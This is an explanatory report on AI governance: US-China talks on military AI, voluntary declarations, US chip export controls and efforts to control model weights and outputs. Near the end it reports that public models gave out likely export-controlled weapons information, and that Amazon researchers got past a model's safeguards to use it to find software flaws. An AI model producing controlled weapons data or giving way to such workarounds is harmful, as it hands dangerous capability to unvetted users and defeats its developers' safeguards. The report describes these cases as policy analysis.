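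Trump and Xi reached a second understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's account from the next day. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The first rule would cover a drone's choice of a single target, but the second might let drones choose thousands of targets once a general had approved the campaign.

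No agreed text exists that could show which version is right. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions.

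On the same trip, the leaders joined Russia's president in a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That sentence dates from the 1980s, so it was much easier to agree on than a new rule about AI. Even so, the missing text is a reason to treat the Shenzhen understanding as a statement of intent. Nothing published so far gives it legal force, and either president, or a successor, could abandon it without formally withdrawing from anything.

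On 20 November, Trump went further and said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no content, date or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the September summit he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". His position on bilateral limits changed in two months while, by KJZZ's account, technical outages were growing in the United States. A multilateral conference could hardly have responded so quickly.

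The change did not extend to global rules. A day before he announced the guardrails, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, and describes its dialogue with Washington as one way toward global governance. Other countries are not part of that dialogue, although a failure of American or Chinese AI could harm them too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thinks even an arms control treaty between the United States and China is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

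### Voluntary declarations and the Bridgetown summit

Summits outside the UN's treaty bodies can produce a declaration in a few days because governments sign only if they want to, and the text creates no legal duties. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, led by middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea, are an example. The meetings also include companies, engineers and campaigners, so participants can discuss how to test a system or train its operators as well as what the law should say.

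Support for voluntary declarations can fall. More than 60 states endorsed the outcomes in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Ariga thinks that some governments feared a disadvantage against competitors, and that others were unsure how signing would affect their relations with Washington or Beijing. The fears that delay treaties therefore also affect declarations, even though a signatory can ignore a declaration without breaking the law.

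Another voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, had more than 50 endorsements by August 2024, but China, Russia and Israel had not joined. Its principles apply to military organisations, and Rosen points out that they may not cover intelligence agencies such as the CIA, even when those agencies use AI to find targets for the armed forces. She still considered policies and declarations more promising than a treaty, because governments could adopt them sooner and extend them later. The low turnout at A Coruña is evidence against the hope that support would keep growing.

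At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year, with independent oversight.

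Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit sought common principles and methods that each country could adapt to its own system, not a treaty or binding rules. Despite the similar name, the framework is not a proposal for a framework convention. The summit therefore did not need American consent to a treaty, but it also created no duties for any state or company. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

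The summit also addressed poorer countries' lack of technical capacity, which a quick agreement among major powers might leave out. Mediafax cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A government without such a team could sign good rules and still be unable to test a model or respond to an attack. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

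Governments can give voluntary commitments some force by making them a condition of something that companies or other states need. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Ariga similarly suggests that members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that cooperates on secure supply chains for chips and AI, could require common safety tests before a company may supply joint projects. A government can enforce such conditions through its own laws and purchasing without waiting for a treaty, but it has little influence over companies that do not need its market.

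### Whether early rules freeze bad definitions

Some opponents of quick treaties worry more about writing bad law than about losing an advantage. They argue that AI changes so fast that today's definitions may exempt dangerous systems or forbid harmless ones within a few years. Once dozens of states have ratified a text, correcting it may take as long as negotiating it did. This argument has some merit, especially for rules that rely on a compute threshold or a benchmark score.

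Negotiators can reduce the problem by defining the prohibition broadly and leaving technical lists to an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all toxic chemicals except those kept for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry. Its lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, so the nerve agents used in Salisbury were illegal as weapons even before the parties listed them. A similar AI treaty could forbid, for example, the deliberate use of AI to attack hospitals, and keep the list of required safety tests in an annex. This approach works less well for a ban on dangerous abilities, because negotiators cannot define those by purpose.

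A time limit is another safeguard. If a rule expires after five years unless states renew it, a bad definition will not last indefinitely. However, the rule may lapse just when it has become valuable, as the ban on bombing from balloons did for several of the great powers.

Waiting also has risks. Watts finds that weapons already integrated into military operations tend to be hard to regulate, so a later treaty may have better definitions but fewer willing members. CNAS also finds that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. The 1997 ban on mines probably helped make the cluster munitions treaty possible, and Cold War limits on nuclear arms seem to have made further limits easier. An early, modest agreement on AI could help later negotiations even if states soon had to replace its definitions. Much depends on the amendment rule, because a single state that benefits from an early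 mistake can block its correction if amendments require consensus, but not if a majority can change the technical parts.

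## How do controls on chips work, and have they held?

The United States first restricted China's access to AI chips in October 2022, and has since tightened the controls, relaxed some of them and tightened them again. American officials want to protect national security and keep a technological lead, and have accepted no limit on the chips American companies use at home. The controls are still the largest test so far of whether governments can restrict AI by controlling its inputs.

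### Who makes advanced chips

Chips suit export controls because officials can count them, developers need them by the thousand, and a few companies dominate each stage of production.

| Stage | Main companies | Home states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Taiwan, South Korea |
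| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

No country controls every stage of chip production. The United States partly makes up for this with its *foreign direct product rules*, which apply American export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American technology, so TSMC may need an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

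The controls cover both finished chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, says they aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own. Both are needed because, if China could import the equipment freely, a ban on chips would only delay it until its own factories caught up.

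### How a rule applies to one chip

Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. To decide whether a company may export it, officials start with its *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

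1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Since October 2023, the controls have covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also cover some weaker chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

The exporter next checks the chip's destination. The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, 22 states under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter can send an H200 to a German company in Germany without a licence.

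An exporter also needs a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, because the rule depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. According to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, BIS announced in May 2026 that it would enforce this requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

If the sale needs a licence, officials apply a review policy. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception, while under *case-by-case review* they weigh each application on its merits. Switching from one policy to the other can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled chips.

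Finally, the controls still apply after a chip's first sale. A buyer who wants to send it to a third country needs permission for a *re-export*, and one who passes it to another company in the same country may need permission for an *in-country transfer*. US officials can rarely see these transactions, so this step is the hardest to enforce.

### From October 2022 to January 2026

The first rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chip-making equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Among chips, it covered only those that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its best products but had slower connections. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with performance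 density. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is well suited to running finished models.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to the list and issued two more foreign direct product rules. The measures aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check more carefully who they were making chips for. A few months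 earlier, analysts had found a component made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, which could not lawfully buy it.

The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, also came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but it exempted eighteen allies and partners and let most other countries import chips up to a national cap (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

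The new administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25 percent, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

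The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The first limit is just above AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, and well below Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000. Exporters also have to meet several conditions:

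- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot gain access remotely.

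Re-exports stayed under a presumption of denial, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China to get the easier review.

Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would take some of this discretion away from the president. It would require licences to export chips above one performance level, ban exports of chips above a second level to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, opposed the bill.

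### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, who received only the results. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

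The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force three days later, changed this. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that they know gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

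The threshold equals 758 H100s or H200s. Running at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, as assumed earlier for sixteen chips, they deliver about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about a month, and a run of 10^26 would take more than eight years. Developers can therefore do research and train medium-sized models without a licence, but will need one to train a leading model.

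Exporters must find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Only rentals by companies from the listed countries count towards the threshold, so an operator can serve other customers without limit. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent chips in Texas that it could not rent in Malaysia, unless another law prevents it.

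BIS addressed two other routes in the same rule. It now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It also made it harder for a foreign factory to treat a Chinese-designed chip as uncontrolled.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority, and that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, which may surprise companies that relied on its advice.

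### Fast rules and reluctant allies

A government acting alone can close a loophole within months, as BIS did in 2023 by limiting chips' performance density, but its successor can drop the rule just as quickly. The H200 rule took effect 38 days after Trump's announcement. BIS did not have to invite comments first, because American export law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. By contrast, the experts in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons needed three years to agree on a non-binding text.

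Getting allies to adopt similar controls is harder. After the first American rule, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell China equipment that their American competitors could not. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, and BIS widened its list that October, apparently to match them. Neither government named China as the target, and no treaty obliges either to keep its controls. They also have a lot of business to lose, since ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. The Wassenaar Arrangement could not easily adopt a common list, because Russia is a member and can block it.

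The United States therefore relies on pressure as well as persuasion. The November rule threatens import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Some governments may cooperate without being threatened. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But a state that complies out of fear of losing chips has less reason to look for violations than one that shares the aim of the controls.

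### Licences, deliveries and smuggled chips

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of licences for H200s and comparable AMD chips. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for buyers with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals only permit sales, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

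Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Chinese buyers had received none by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In the three months to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's family to China, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

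| Stage | H200-class chips |
|---|---|
| Requested from BIS | More than 3.4 million |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| In Nvidia's stock in August, mainly for China | About 500,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales from August to October | About 80,000 |

Beijing caused much of the gap between approvals and deliveries. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials feared large imports of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry, and also saw a cybersecurity risk. When they allowed purchases in July, they required companies to say how many chips they needed and why. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the following weeks. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each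 company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Companies could use those chips in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, but data centres there have little spare space or power.

Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China in November, despite its licences. It told investors on the 17th and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that older chips needed no further restrictions, so Nvidia could presumably resume. American licensing, Chinese import limits and Nvidia's own decision have all reduced deliveries since January, so the low numbers are poor evidence that the American controls worked. The approvals show that Washington was willing to let China have far more computing power than it has received.

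The records also raise doubts about how BIS chose the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received permission to buy 272,000 chips, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list throughout the licensing period. The Pentagon briefly listed the other three in February and listed them again in June, after BIS had approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

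Figures for licensed sales exclude smuggled chips, for which only rough estimates exist. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Such cases show that some buyers get around the controls, but the total is hard to estimate from the smuggling that is detected.

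Even a correct total of smuggled chips would not show whether the controls have held, because that also depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The 3.4 million they requested in about five months gives some idea of the demand. They may have asked for more than they expected to get, but even a third of that number would be several times the median smuggling estimate for a whole year. On these figures, the controls let some chips through but keep out most of the chips that Chinese companies want.

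### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Traces of banned chips in Chinese models, reported in a study, are more indirect evidence. If they are reliable, they can show what hardware a developer used, but not how the developer got it. A company might have smuggled the chips, rented them legally in Malaysia or bought them before the ban. DeepSeek, for example, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. To prove a violation, investigators would also need dates, locations and contracts.

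Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best models overall. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so critics take the short lag as a sign that the controls have failed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released K3, which nearly matched the most advanced American models, according to Goel.

However, the lag is a weak measure of how well the controls work. Nobody knows how long it would be without them, and Chinese developers can also catch up by using better algorithms, distilling American models or drawing on chips they bought earlier. The lag also reflects only the best models, and a country with few chips may be able to train one excellent model but lack the capacity to run millions of copies. Four months is not necessarily a short time either, because METR's time horizon doubles in that period on the faster estimates.

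Chinese decisions are perhaps better evidence. Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips but still allowed imports of Nvidia's H200. According to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), it did so to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Most Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips, though they are moving inference to domestic ones. Beijing is unlikely to have made this exception if domestic chips had been good enough and plentiful. But American laboratories are also short of computing power, so the controls may explain only part of China's shortage.

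### Objections and replies

Critics say that the controls speed up the industry they are supposed to hold back. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips and adapt its software to them. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times that domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks. He finds training harder to replace, because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Chen expects the H20s and H200s already in China to sustain current operations for six to twelve months. He expects the main difficulty to come when companies need larger clusters for their next models.

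The Trump administration used a version of this objection to justify selling the H200. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) announcement, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them over. Opponents reply that the H200 has military uses. In a letter reported by Fox News (*Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*), Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications".

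The dispute over selling American chips to China depends largely on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei lacks customers, American sales take business away from it and may slow its progress. If it lacks lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, it will sell every chip it can make, and each imported H200 adds to China's total supply. China still has no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which supports the second view for now. But that view depends on the equipment controls, which in turn depend on the Netherlands and Japan.

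Better algorithms weaken chip controls just as they weaken compute thresholds for training, because a company can do more each year with the chips it already has. Defenders of the controls reply that American companies can use the same methods on more chips to stay ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The defenders' argument is good if the aim is to keep a lead, but much weaker if the aim is to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, because a developer a year behind will still reach that level.

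The policy has also changed too often for anyone to plan around it. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. An ally that gives up sales to China may find a year later that an American company has permission to make those sales. Kessler argues that export controls should evolve with technology, and the H200 was two generations old by late 2026. That could justify relaxing controls steadily as chips age, but it hardly justifies the reversals on the H20 within a few months.

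China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and armed forces need. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced that even foreign-made products containing small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence, a rule similar in reach to the American foreign direct product rules. The next month, China suspended its rare-earth rule for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Supporters of chip controls can argue that the United States should find other sources of these minerals, though new mines and refineries take years to build.

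States that make no advanced chips complain that the suppliers write rules for everyone else. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), called the AI Diffusion Rule a "global rationing system" that put India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in a middle tier. Allies and partners were among those who protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

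The November rule is narrower but is open to the same complaint. An American company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence if the supplier reports the transaction each month, while a Malaysian company needs permission from Washington. Chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Defenders can answer that American courts and regulators have more power over American companies, and that a rule acceptable to every buyer would take years to negotiate. Buyers might accept this defence more readily if the suppliers also limited themselves. The January 2026 rule instead requires exporters to serve American customers first and caps China's share at half of the American share.

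## Can models, algorithms and know-how be controlled?

Customs officers can count the chips in a shipment, but a model file, a training method or an engineer's experience can leave a country over the internet or in somebody's head. Governments have long had export rules for intangible technology, but they wrote them mostly for weapon designs and industrial software, and the rules have proved awkward to apply to AI.

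### How four intangible items travel

Algorithms spread through papers, talks and public code libraries, and most of the basic ones have been public for years. A good engineer can rebuild one from a description. Companies keep a few methods secret, but these can leak by email or through an employee who changes jobs. A control would have to separate those methods from an enormous amount of ordinary mathematics.

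Training data ranges from web pages that anyone can collect to small, expensive sets that experts have labelled by hand. It can be transferred by download, through shared cloud storage or on a disk. Controlling web text would achieve little, so controls would have to target the specialised sets. SIPRI points out that data gradually becomes specific to a purpose as people select and label it, so officials could look for signs of that purpose.

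Model weights are easier to define because they are a particular file. Barnett puts the top open models at one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. A control on secret weights has to stop every unauthorised copy, because anyone who gets one can post it publicly.

Expertise moves when people travel, teach, change jobs or join a video call. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) found that in past cases involving nuclear, biological and conventional weapons, technical data often had limited effect unless someone who understood it also helped the recipient, and that both together were often of limited use without controlled physical goods. Model weights fit this pattern only partly, because a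 finished model needs only some chips, ordinary software and a few technicians, whereas a drawing of a uranium centrifuge is of little use without skilled engineers and special materials.

Enforcement is hard for all four. SIPRI says that authorities have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics, and that some researchers may not realise they are exporters. Those who do may have to log every email and upload that contains controlled technology. According to Bromley and Maletta, they may also have to check the nationalities of their audience before giving a talk.

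### Applying the Wassenaar tests

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists mostly name physical items and then add the software and technology that go with them. The lists cover software that they describe directly or that was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means the specific information necessary for those activities, in the form of technical data or personal assistance. It is controlled only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the performance that put the item on the list.

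Suppose a list covered missile sensors that recognise a vehicle from more than ten kilometres away. The extra information that takes a sensor's range past ten kilometres would be "required" in this sense, but information that helps a factory build a nine-kilometre sensor would not, even if every longer-range sensor also depended on it.

Export controls generally exempt basic scientific research, information in the public domain and software that anyone can buy from a shop. *Catch-all controls* cover unlisted items if they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo.

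The table applies these tests to two cases. In the first, a company has trained a model to pick out armoured vehicles, using infrared images that its country's defence ministry recorded and labelled. The company wants to send the model to a missile maker abroad. In the second, a developer posts a general language model for anyone to download.

| Item | Targeting model | General open-weight model |
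|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Usually free, because it has many other uses | Free |
| Training data | Licence likely if the missile's listed performance depends on it | Usually free |
| Weights | Licence likely, as software specially designed or modified for a weapon | Free once anyone may download them |
| Expertise | Licence likely for help with building or using the missile | Free unless it serves a forbidden end use |

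The targeting model is easier to control. The company knows its customer, the data is secret and its purpose is obvious. SIPRI notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission it, which makes the rules easier to apply. If the company had fine-tuned a public image-recognition model, the word "modified" would still cover the result. But the public model would remain uncontrolled, and a foreign missile maker with its own infrared images could fine-tune it without importing anything controlled.

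The tests hardly affect the general model, even if it is far more capable, because its developer did not design it for a weapon and has put it in the public domain. A catch-all control might apply if the developer sent engineers to help an embargoed army adapt the model, but a developer who posts it publicly doesn't know who will download it. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

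States also interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same model may need a licence in one country and not in another. SIPRI wants governments to publish their interpretations and say which uses of AI should trigger a control, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests adding sensitive applications such as facial recognition to the control lists, either at Wassenaar or in the European Union. Russia could block such additions at Wassenaar, and CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* describes it as increasingly obstructive there since it invaded Ukraine. The European Union could add them to its own list without Russian consent.

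### The American licence for model weights

The United States tried to control general models directly in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its worldwide chip licences, also restricted exports of the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including fine-tuning. That threshold is a hundred times the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and officials would refuse it by default outside a small group of allies.

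The entry excluded any model whose weights were already public and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest open model. Each larger open release would therefore have raised the effective threshold. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes a further exemption for companies that build on open weights. They could add up to 10^25 operations of their own training, or 10 percent of the training total if that was more, and keep the result secret without needing a licence. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was roughly 2 × 10^25.

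These exemptions followed from the rule's aim, since requiring a licence for a file that rivals can already download protects nothing. They also meant that the control could only preserve a lead over open models, by restricting the spread of abilities that those models did not yet have.

The rule covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips under American control. A Chinese company would therefore have needed American permission to give its own model to another Chinese company inside China, as Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains. American officials would probably have struggled to detect such a transfer, let alone prevent it.

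They never had to try, because the Trump administration announced just before the compliance deadline in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS, which had issued the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The announcement did not repeal the rule, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that its text stayed in the federal code. Holland & Knight report that BIS deleted the entry on weights only in November 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. The episode therefore doesn't show whether companies would have complied or whether the control would have slowed anyone down.

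American controls on AI software have otherwise been narrow. In January 2020, for example, BIS listed certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that officials held back because broader controls would not work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American development, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. Controls on general models do poorly on all three criteria while comparable models can be downloaded from China. Defenders of a control on weights can reply that the most capable models are still closed and American, and that even a delay of several months may give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

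### Answers from a model that stays at home

A foreign user can benefit from a model whose weights never leave the United States. Someone in an embargoed country can, for example, ask an American chatbot for help with a radar component. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the answer itself can be an export. American law defines controlled technical information by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

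The Law Reform Institute tested whether public AI models give out information covered by arms export controls. It worked with a specialist who used to assess such material for the State Department, and asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons technology. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably require an arms export licence. The testers did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined user could probably get more. But they did not build anything from the answers, which may have contained serious errors.

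Much of what models produce repeats public information and is therefore exempt from export controls. However, a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication. According to Just Security, the company that runs the model is most likely to be the legal exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

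The company would also have to know who is asking. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Classifying the information is also slow, and a single technical document can take an expert hours. A company could make its model refuse every question close to a controlled subject, but the model would then refuse questions about much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing. Just Security proposes strict safeguards for the most sensitive technologies and more tolerance for the rest.

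On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. The order was an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

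The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it ran the test itself and wanted the order lifted. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations and "their foreign national employees" use Mythos again, according to the letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

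Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the authority plausible. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

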